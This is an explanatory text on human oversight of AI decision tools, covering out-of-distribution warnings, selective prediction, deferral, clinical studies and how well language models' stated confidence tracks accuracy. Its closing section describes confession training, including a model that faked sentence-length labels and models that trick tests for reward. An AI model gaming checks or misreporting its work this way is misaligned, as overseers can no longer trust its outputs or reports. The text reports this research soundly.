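
If the radiologist, who is right on 85% of both kinds of scan, reads every flagged scan herself, the results are:

| | Scans | Right answers |
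|---|---|---|
| Portable, flagged: she reads them | 160 | 136 |
| Portable, not flagged: she accepts the software's answer | 40 | 28 |
| Ordinary, flagged: she reads them | 80 | 68 |
| Ordinary, not flagged: she accepts the software's answer | 720 | 684 |
| Total | 1,000 | 916 |

This is better than the 900 she would get by accepting everything, but worse than the 930 she would get from an exact list of portable scans. She loses six right answers because of the 40 missed scans and eight because of the 80 false alarms.

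### When the unfamiliar case is rare

The same detector can do harm if portable scans are rarer. If a share *π* of scans are portable, and the detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the others, then the share of flags that are on portable scans is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose only 20 scans in 1,000 are portable. The detector flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 ordinary ones, so only 14% of the flags are on portable scans. If the radiologist reads all 114 flagged scans herself, she gains 16 × 0.15 = 2.4 right answers on the portable scans and loses 98 × 0.10 = 9.8 on the ordinary ones, so she would do better to ignore the detector.

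To break even, she needs at least 40% of the flags to be on portable scans, since each correct flag gains 0.15 right answers on average and each false alarm loses 0.10. With this detector, portable scans would have to make up about 8% of all scans. A stricter threshold helps only slightly. If the detector flagged half of the portable scans and 1% of the ordinary ones, about half of its flags would be correct, and the net gain would be half a right answer per 1,000 scans.

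Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports a detector with 99% accuracy and a 2% false-positive rate, tested on 50 brain scans of the right kind and 50 images that didn't belong, such as photographs. If one image in 100 at a clinic didn't belong, and the detector caught all of these but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, only about a third of its flags would be correct. The 2% rate comes from one wrongly flagged scan out of 50, so the true rate could be as high as 10%, and then fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The test left out damaged MRI slices and brain CTs, which the paper acknowledges would be harder to detect.

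People who see too many false alarms may stop responding to them, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue. Hospitals have installed alerts that raise too many false alarms, as the first Epic sepsis model showed. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022), eight physicians tried several kinds of alert alongside an AI's reading of chest X-rays. Three said at least one kind may have slowed them down, and one called the alert for unfamiliar images "more of a nuisance than anything."

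That session lasted about 50 minutes and contained far more unusual cases than a normal day would. It shows that an alert can irritate a doctor, but not how she will respond to the five-hundredth one. In the original example, the detector's flags gave the radiologist 16 more right answers. If she tired of the flags and read only half of the flagged scans, picked at random, she would gain eight. If only 14% of the flags were true, she would be right to stop reading them, so telling her to pay attention would be the wrong remedy.

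### What people do with an outlier warning

The best evidence that warnings can help comes from experiments in which people corrected an AI's numerical predictions. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues reasoned that people should make larger corrections on outliers (cases unlike the training data) than on ordinary cases. Participants who saw both kinds of case corrected them by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only outliers or only ordinary cases.

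Suppose an AI's predictions are 2 too low on ordinary cases and 20 too low on outliers. Someone who adds 11 to every prediction is always off by 9. People who see only one kind of case can settle on the right correction, but people who see both have to notice which kind each case is.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people when a case was an outlier (a warning), when it was ordinary (an endorsement), or both.

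| Message | Reduction in distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warnings on outliers | 35% |
| Endorsements on ordinary cases | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

The endorsements usefully add to the evidence on warnings because they mark cases as familiar, whereas people in the bird and hotel-review experiments had to infer that an unflagged case was safe. The benefit also held in a third experiment, with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

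The messages followed directly from the input values, so people presumably saw no false alarms. A hospital's detector would be less dependable. If all 760 unflagged scans carried an endorsement, 40 of the endorsements would be on portable scans, where the software is wrong three times in ten. An endorsement should therefore describe only what the detector measured, using words such as "similar to the scans used in testing" rather than "reliable."

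Park and colleagues showed why the wording matters. They converted their detector's output to a scale from 0 to 100, called it a "confidence score," and showed simulated results from the three health models to 192 members of the public. When the score was displayed, people trusted high-scoring results more, were more willing to act on them, and were more suspicious of low-scoring results. They also became fairly good at picking out which inputs would get a high score.

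But the researchers asked about trust and willingness to act in imaginary situations, and did not measure whether people made better decisions. The score also measured how familiar a case was, not how likely the model was to be right, so anyone who read it as ordinary confidence would have been badly misled. By design, 95% of familiar cases scored at least 90, although the lung-sound model was right on only 79% of them. With the detector in the table above, more than half of the recordings from the other stethoscope would also have scored at least 90, and the model was right on 2% of those recordings.

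In Radensky and colleagues' study, all four physicians who were not radiologists wanted the alert about unfamiliar images, but only one of the four radiologists did. The unfamiliar images were children's X-rays, which could plausibly cause problems for a model trained on adults' X-rays. Four of the eight physicians said the alert led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. A longer version that included typical training images for comparison was mostly unhelpful, and one physician had to read the message several times to understand it.

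The same researchers then tested alerts with 33 radiologists and found no gain in accuracy. This second study tested only alerts for unusually high or low AI confidence, so it is not evidence against warnings about unfamiliar images. It also left little room for improvement, because the radiologists were right on about seven of the eight X-rays with unusual AI confidence before they saw the AI's suggestion.

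### Whether people notice without a warning

A warning adds little if people already rely on the system less when a case is unfamiliar. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people AI predictions about whether defendants would reoffend and, from short biographies, what people's professions were. Some of the cases differed from the AI's training data, for example younger defendants when the AI was trained on older ones.

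Designers can't count on people to notice unfamiliar cases on their own. When predicting reoffending, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases, but when predicting professions, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also found that people relied more on a model when the data were unfamiliar. Making them aware that the model's accuracy might differ on such data reduced their overreliance.

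Liu and colleagues also found that people working with the AI came closer to the accuracy of the AI alone on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, and occasionally did slightly better than it when predicting reoffending. But the gap can shrink simply because the AI gets worse, so this doesn't show that people became better at correcting it, and is not by itself a strong reason to bring in human judgment when cases change.

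### Giving the warning a next step

The experiments' results differ partly because the tasks did. Someone who is correcting a number can respond to a warning with a larger correction, but a radiologist has to choose between yes and no, and a warning that an image is unusual doesn't favor either answer. Expertise matters too. The radiologists could read the X-rays without help, so they had less use for a warning about the AI than the other physicians, who probably relied on the AI more.

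The warning "This image is unlike those used in testing" leaves the radiologist to guess how often the software is wrong on such images and what to do about it. The hospital can make it more useful by adding both, as in "This scan is unlike those used in testing. The software is wrong on about 1 in 5 flagged scans. Read this one yourself." The error rate has to come from flagged scans with known answers, and it needs a retest date like any other failure warning.

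Naming the scanner in each flag would help further. If the radiologist knew that the software has trouble with portable scanners, she could accept its answers on the 80 flagged ordinary scans and read only the 160 portable ones. She would then get 924 right instead of 916, while reading a third fewer scans. If nobody can explain a flag, she might not want the software's answer at all. Radensky and colleagues asked six physicians about less reliable suggestions, and two said they would not want them.

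## Withholding the answer and saying why

Software can also withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong and leave the case to a person, a design researchers call selective prediction. A radiologist can't be misled by a wrong answer that the software withholds, but she also loses any right answers it withholds, and she has to decide what a missing answer means.

### Score, threshold and coverage

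A selective system needs a score for each case and a threshold. It answers if the score reaches the threshold and withholds its answer otherwise. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, define the usual measures. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. For a score *c*(*x*) and a threshold *τ*,

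coverage = P(*c*(*x*) ≥ *τ*)

error on answered cases = P(the answer is wrong | *c*(*x*) ≥ *τ*)

Suppose the hospital's software scores ordinary scans at 95% and portable scans at 70%, and the hospital sets the threshold at 80%. The software then answers the 800 ordinary scans and withholds its answer on the 200 portable ones. Coverage is 80%, and the software gets 40 of the 800 answered cases wrong, an error rate of 5%, down from 10% when it answered everything.

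A vendor might advertise the 5%, but the hospital is responsible for all 1,000 patients. The total depends on how well the radiologist reads the other 200 scans.

| Radiologist's accuracy on the withheld scans | Right on those scans (of 200) | Total right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 170 | 930 |
| 75% | 150 | 910 |
| 70% | 140 | 900 |

At 70% there is no gain, because accepting every answer would also give 900. So the hospital needs to know her accuracy on the scans for which the software withholds its answer, which may be harder than average for her too.

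### What a referral costs

Chow's rule, from 1970, gives the best threshold when the penalties for errors and referrals are known. The software should answer when the expected penalty for an error is lower than the penalty for referring the case to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a referral, and the answer is right with probability *p*, the software should answer when 1 − *p* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it answers only when *p* is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is then the same whether *p* is 88% or 96%, so the estimate of *p* has to be accurate only near the threshold.

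Suppose a wrong answer costs $2,000 on average in extra treatment and harm, and reading a scan takes $100 of the radiologist's time. She is wrong on 15% of scans, so referring a scan to her costs an average of $100 + 0.15 × $2,000 = $400. This is a fifth of the cost of a wrong answer, so *c* = 0.2.

| Scan | Expected cost if the software answers | Cost of a referral | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
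| Ordinary | 0.05 × $2,000 = $100 | $400 | Answer |
| Portable | 0.30 × $2,000 = $600 | $400 | Withhold |

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, reach the same threshold by asking when a person should accept a system's answer instead of solving the case alone. They should accept it if the system's confidence is at least

*a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*)

where *a* is the person's accuracy, *λ* is the cost of their effort, and 1 + *β* is the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. For the radiologist this is 0.85 − 100/2,000 = 0.80. If she were right on only 75% of portable scans, the threshold would fall to 0.70, and withholding would no longer save anything. The ten extra right answers would be worth $20,000, but the 200 readings would cost the same amount.

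These figures weight every error equally. A missed pneumothorax usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the hospital may want a higher threshold for "no pneumothorax" than for "pneumothorax." The penalty for a referral can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as *c*(*x*) to allow for this. The penalty is higher at four in the morning, with one radiologist on duty and thirty images waiting, so the software should answer more of the doubtful cases then.

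### Learning to defer

Bansal and colleagues' formula assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case. A method called learning to defer drops this assumption. Developers train a program on past cases to estimate how well the software and the person each do on different kinds of cases. The program then sends each new case to whichever it estimates will do better.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, extend this to several people with different strengths. Such a program could send portable scans to a chest radiologist who is right on 85% of them, but let the software answer when the only person on duty is a trainee who is right on 65%. A single threshold on the software's score would refer the scans to whoever is on duty.

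The program needs records of how each person did, but these are little help with cases unlike any in the past. Gao and colleagues therefore send unfamiliar cases to people, reasoning that people often adapt better. This is sensible when an implant is new to the program but the radiologist has seen it before, though her accuracy is still a guess.

### The hidden number still matters

The system usually decides whether to withhold an answer by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, so it still depends on the score even if the radiologist never sees it. With the overconfident score from the earlier example, 99% on ordinary scans and 90% on portable ones, a threshold of 80% would withhold nothing. Raising the threshold to 95% would withhold the answers on portable scans, but no threshold helps much if the score ranks the scans badly.

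Some rules for withholding an answer don't need a confidence score. A hospital can set its software not to answer on any portable scan, or hide a sepsis score until the blood count is back. Each rule also supplies a reason that the software can display.

### Telling people that the system deferred

The calculations above assume that the radiologist reads a withheld scan just as she would if the hospital had no software. Developers usually assume this too, and test a selective system by combining its answers with ones people gave earlier while working alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) checked this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*.

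The task was to decide whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The cameras often go off because of heat or wind, so most of the pictures are empty. The system deferred to people on about 1% of the images, those with middling scores, where it was less likely than a person to be right. In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers did not tell them that the system had deferred on all 80.

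| Message with the image | Share correct |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The system deferred | 61.9% |
| The system's prediction | About 56.5% |
| The system deferred, and its prediction | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages across pairs of conditions.) People did best when they knew that the system had deferred but not what it had predicted. Seeing a prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions influenced them more than right ones. On its own, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a right one raised it by 5.1. The researchers picked the images so that the system was right on half of them, which is fairly close to real use, where it was right on about 58% of the images it deferred on.

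Bondi and colleagues suspect the message helped because people took it to mean the image was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not measure how long people spent, so this is a guess. They also doubt the result would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the 85% in the hospital example. When people couldn't see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the system had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, no better than guessing. The system was handing over images that people also found hard. The volunteers who originally labeled the whole collection were individually right about 96% of the time. They were different people looking at mostly easier images, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable, but a hospital can't use its radiologists' average accuracy to predict how they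 will do on withheld scans.

### Clinicians who treated too little

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem. They asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, each described in a written case with a chest X-ray. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. An AI model scored the three conditions separately, so the researchers could withhold one score and still show the others.

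Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with the AI. For three of those six, the AI was likely to mislead the clinician about at least one condition. One group of 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading scores. The table covers only the conditions with misleading scores.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
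|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the score removed the unnecessary treatments that the AI had caused, but it did not reduce the missed ones. Clinicians left about as many patients untreated when the AI gave no answer as when it gave a wrong one. Overall accuracy was still seven points below that of clinicians working alone. This difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

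The researchers suggest that clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The clinicians had been warned against this, and had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other two conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia may look less hard for heart failure.

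Neither explanation fits perfectly. If clinicians had read the missing score as "no," they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than clinicians working alone, but they gave about as many. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a score, so the message may have made them less sure of their own judgment. Because the unaided cases always came first, tiredness could explain some of the change.

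Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This could be because people learn what a withheld answer means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was not designed to compare the two groups.

The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. Real software has to predict which of its answers are wrong. In the hospital example, 70% of the withheld answers would have been right.

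The clinicians' results probably apply best to software that checks for several conditions and withholds only some of its findings. If the chest X-ray software looks only for a pneumothorax, nothing else on the screen distracts the radiologist from a withheld answer, as in the wildlife experiment. But if it checks for ten conditions and withholds one finding, she may not notice.

### When a blank looks like an all-clear

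Studies of mammography tools also suggest that people are reassured when a tool marks nothing. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with a tool that marked suspicious areas. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the tool had failed to mark 20 of those cancers correctly. The readers caught only 52% of the cancers, so few that the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without the tool. The second group caught significantly more, and the difference was largest for the cancers the tool had failed to mark.

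The researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, so one group may have been more skilled. But the result agrees with the later eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which ten readers worked both with and without a tool and missed more unmarked cancers when they used it.

An explicit all-clear seems worse than silence. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 people without medical training search mammograms for cancer, which was present in one image out of ten. Some participants saw a message only when the software suspected a cancer, while others saw one on every image, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent." Those who saw a message on every image missed more cancers and were misled more by the software's misses. Everyone used the software, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm silence does on its own.

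Software that displays only positive findings uses a blank to mean "nothing found." If it also leaves a blank when it withholds an answer, the radiologist can't tell an image the software classified as clear from one it couldn't classify. Selective software therefore needs a visible third message, besides "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax," that looks different enough from a negative result that she won't confuse them when reading quickly.

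### What to say instead

The software could say nothing about why it has no answer, say that it is uncertain, or give the specific reason.

| What appears in place of the answer | How a radiologist might take it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The scan is clear | Readers missed more cancers that a tool had left unmarked |
| "The model defers to you" | This is a hard case, or nothing was found | Higher accuracy on wildlife photographs, more missed treatments in hospital cases |
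| "No answer: portable scanner" | Look for what the software misses on these scans | None of these experiments tested a reason specific to the case |

Some designs deliberately don't tell the radiologist that the software was unsure. In the simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, radiologists received both the suspicious and the uncertain examinations without the AI's classification, so a low score could not reassure them about an uncertain one. This only works if both kinds of examination arrive together and look the same.

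A specific reason is the most promising message, though the evidence for it is indirect. In the woodpecker task, people overrode the AI when they knew it often confused two species that they could tell apart themselves. People also corrected an AI's predictions better when they knew which cases were outliers. On a portable scan, the message could read, "No answer. This software often misses air around the lung on portable scans. This does not mean the scan is clear. Read it yourself." The third sentence is meant to keep readers from taking a withheld answer as a sign that the scan is clear, as the clinicians may have done. The hospital should test the wording, since ticking a box was not enough to prevent that mistake.

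A known failure mode, a missing input or a detector's flag can give the software a reason to report for withholding its answer. A low score alone can't, so when the software has nothing else to go on, the message should say only that the software is unsure and that the scan may not be clear.

Withholding some answers may also affect how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice every time. The other group knew the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers compared the groups on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

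| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert in finance | Accepted 38.2% | Accepted 53.3% |
| Everyone else | Accepted 73.4% | Accepted 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows was significant, but the small drop for everyone else could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld its answer, although the lower effort accounted for only about two points of their 15-point increase. Radiologists are experts too, so they might pay more attention to software that doesn't comment on every scan.

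However, the AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so following it more often could not hurt. The hospital's software is still wrong on 40 of the 800 scans it answers. If withholding some answers made the radiologist trust the rest more, she might catch fewer of those errors. The researchers also chose at random which advice to withhold, so participants could not learn about the AI's weaknesses from which advice was missing.

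### Who gets no answer

Patients who need a portable scan are often too ill to leave their beds. A rule that withholds the software's answer on portable scans would therefore give the sickest patients a different service. This may help them if a rested radiologist reads their scans carefully, or harm them if the scans wait in a queue until morning.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same problem under UK law. In one example, a lender's model is more often uncertain about applicants from groups with little data in past lending records. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions, those applicants wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the uncertainty threshold is the same for everyone.

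They prefer showing the prediction with a yellow flag that marks it as uncertain. This also carries some legal risk, but every applicant at least gets a prediction. They acknowledge that showing the flagged prediction may not lead to better decisions, and people in the wildlife experiment did worse when they were shown the prediction and told that the system had deferred than when they were told only about the deferral. A hospital could compromise by showing the uncertain prediction only after the radiologist has recorded her own reading.

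Withholding answers can also do little for the groups on which a model is least accurate, or even lower its accuracy on them. Jones and colleagues tested withholding on five image and text datasets. Withholding the least confident answers raised average accuracy on all five, but it usually helped most on groups where the model was already accurate. On one language task, when the model answered only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on its second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% on its worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model answered fewer cases.

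Withholding low-confidence answers can lower accuracy when a model is confidently wrong about a group of patients. Suppose the software is right on 60 of 100 patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain yet, and it is confident in 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If it withholds the rest, it answers 50 cases and gets 20 right, so its accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. Using real chest X-rays, Jones and colleagues found that withholding sometimes raised accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it for patients with fluid around the lung but no tube or other device.

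The hospital should therefore check both coverage and the error on answered cases for each group of patients. Forcing equal coverage is not a good fix. If the software withheld 20% of each kind of scan, and its score couldn't rank scans of the same kind, the radiologist would read 40 portable scans and 160 ordinary ones. The total would be 890, which is worse than accepting every answer.

In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) describe a more sophisticated adjustment, which changes a finished model's scores to meet limits on both unfairness and the share of withheld answers, using cases without known answers. Jones and colleagues had more success by training models to be about equally accurate across groups. Withholding answers then improved accuracy for every group. But the developers have to know which group each training case belongs to,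 and a hospital usually can't retrain a vendor's software.

### The extra reading

Selective prediction saves work only if people stop checking the cases the system answers. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife project, volunteers would have had to sort about 109,000 images a month. If the system deferred on 1%, they would sort about 1,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. Missing a zebra does little harm, so nobody needs to look at the rest. In a hospital, a radiologist may have to sign off on every scan, so carefully reading the ones the system defers on would add to the checking she already does.

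*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest trial of such a system in practice, covering 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, reserved an alert for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, and left the rest unlabeled. Radiologists still read every examination, typically spending 16 seconds on those tagged normal, 30 seconds on unlabeled ones, and 99 seconds on those that set off the alert.

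With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number for more tests. They chose when to use it, so the researchers had to adjust for that statistically. The study also tested the tags and alerts together, so it doesn't show how much leaving the uncertain cases unlabeled contributed.

The alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, so she had to form her own view first. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The normal tag was less protective. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal, but only because they still read those examinations.

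The extra reading can also grow without anyone changing the threshold. If the hospital buys more portable scanners and they produce 600 of every 1,000 scans, the software will withhold 600 answers instead of 200. A radiologist who rushes through them may be right on fewer than 85%, and if her accuracy drops to 70%, she will do no better than the software.

To prevent this, the hospital can cap the number of withheld answers, as Bondi and colleagues did. Suppose the mix of scans is the original one, but the hospital has time to read only 100 of the 200 portable scans. The software would then have to answer the other 100, and the total would be 760 + 85 + 70 = 915. Those 100 answers should carry the warning that the software is wrong about three times in ten.

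## When the system reports on its own failures

The hospital had to find out for itself when its X-ray software fails, because the software produces only a finding and a score. A language model can also describe its doubts in words, and an agent that has worked on a task for an hour can report what it did. These accounts are easy to get and can cover problems nobody thought to test for. But the model generates them the same way it generates its answers, so they can be wrong too.

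### Three sources for one warning

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's language model for a drug's starting dose, and it answers "50 mg." A warning beside that answer could come from three sources.

| Source | Example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outsiders | "Wrong on 1 in 10 dosing questions in our test" | The test questions differ from this one, the model has changed since, or the answer key has errors |
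| A signal computed from the model | "Gave the same dose in 7 of 10 repeated answers" | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| The model's own account | "I may be confusing this with the long-acting form" | The model does not detect its mistake, or its training favored a different account |

Answer keys contain more errors than one might expect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks but had to drop 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Including the faulty tasks made the agents look more overconfident than they were, because a confident right answer could be marked wrong.

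Repeating the question doesn't help if the model learned the wrong dose from a widely copied web page, because it may give that same dose every time. Computed signals still separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own words do. In four models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured an AUC of 0.53 to 0.60 for confidence stated in words and 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence computed from the models' internal probabilities. Recalibrating the stated confidence cut its calibration error from 16–27 points to about 3 points or less but could not improve the AUC. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found that computed signals discriminated better, on average across five models.

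Many vendors don't give customers access to the internal probabilities. A hospital can still ask any model the same question ten times, but it has to pay for each answer.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of stated confidence varied widely among 15 models from 2025 and 2026. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. These probabilities were graded with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would score, on average, 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

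Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is less confident when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% every time. Its lower score shows that its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Some of that separation was easy, because a quarter of the questions were unanswerable by design, such as one about the color of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day, and even a weak model can be trained to state 25% for those.

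GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident that it could solve open problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Eighty-seven were clearly stated and still open. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on these, but solved nine (10.3%). Part of the gap is probably due to how the problems were selected, because a problem was more likely to make the list if the model had overestimated its chances.

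The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, but only five of the other 70. The AUC was 0.71, about the same as for the X-ray score that separates portable scans from ordinary ones. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to tell whether to expect a solution.

The model made those forecasts before trying the problems. Confidence stated afterward is generally more informative, according to *Beyond Calibration* (2026). In mathematics, the AUC for Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence rose from 0.50 before solving a problem to 0.79 after, although the gains were modest for factual recall. A designer who wants a confidence figure should therefore ask for it after the answer.

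Newer models have improved more on calibration than on discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only on the customer-service tasks. On general assistant tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, it did not improve, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Better discrimination would have helped overseers more, because poor discrimination is harder to fix than poor calibration.

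A system's confidence may also be least useful when an overseer disagrees with it. In the trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, when the human team and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance. One AI player answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. The AI players ran on models such as GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better.

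### What readers make of an explanation

Most language models don't display a confidence figure unless someone asks, so readers judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works by having 301 Americans read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out much that readers could have used.

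A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in the same answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure." But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the phrase alone.

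The phrases moved people's estimates in the right direction. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But most readers didn't know the subject, so their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. The models used, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now old.

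A model could also explain why it is uncertain. Warren and colleagues tried this in their fact-checking experiment. One group read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted. Another read explanations of the AI's verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

| Type of explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
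|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

People who read about the uncertainty used slightly fewer verdicts of both kinds, but the differences between the groups were not significant. Everyone saw the percentage and could open the documents, so the explanations may have added little. Some people also found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. In one, the AI judged a claim false with 31% certainty, then listed one reason that raised its certainty and two that lowered it.

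Even a sensible question from an AI system can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant recommended things like an apartment or a car to 180 people. It first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement they had been given. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

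The assistant also used their answers to tailor its recommendations, so the questions alone may not have caused the result. But the result is still a reason for caution about self-reports, because an overseer who reads two well-put doubts may assume that the model checked everything else.

### Rewarding a confession

Developers can train a model to give a more honest account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that works like this:

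1. The model answers a request. Its training rewards the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A new message asks for a "confession." In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult choices.
3. A separate program scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. That score affects only how the model learns to write confessions. It never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

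In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, which could fool a program that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not followed the instruction.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why we can expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Training will then favor the trick. The model could also try to trick the program that scores its confession, again with a 50% chance of success. But an honest confession is easy to write and verify, because the model only has to show how it tricked the tests. If the scoring program accepts honest confessions more than half the time, honesty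 earns more reward. The model keeps its reward for the trick either way, so this training reveals cheating but does not discourage it.

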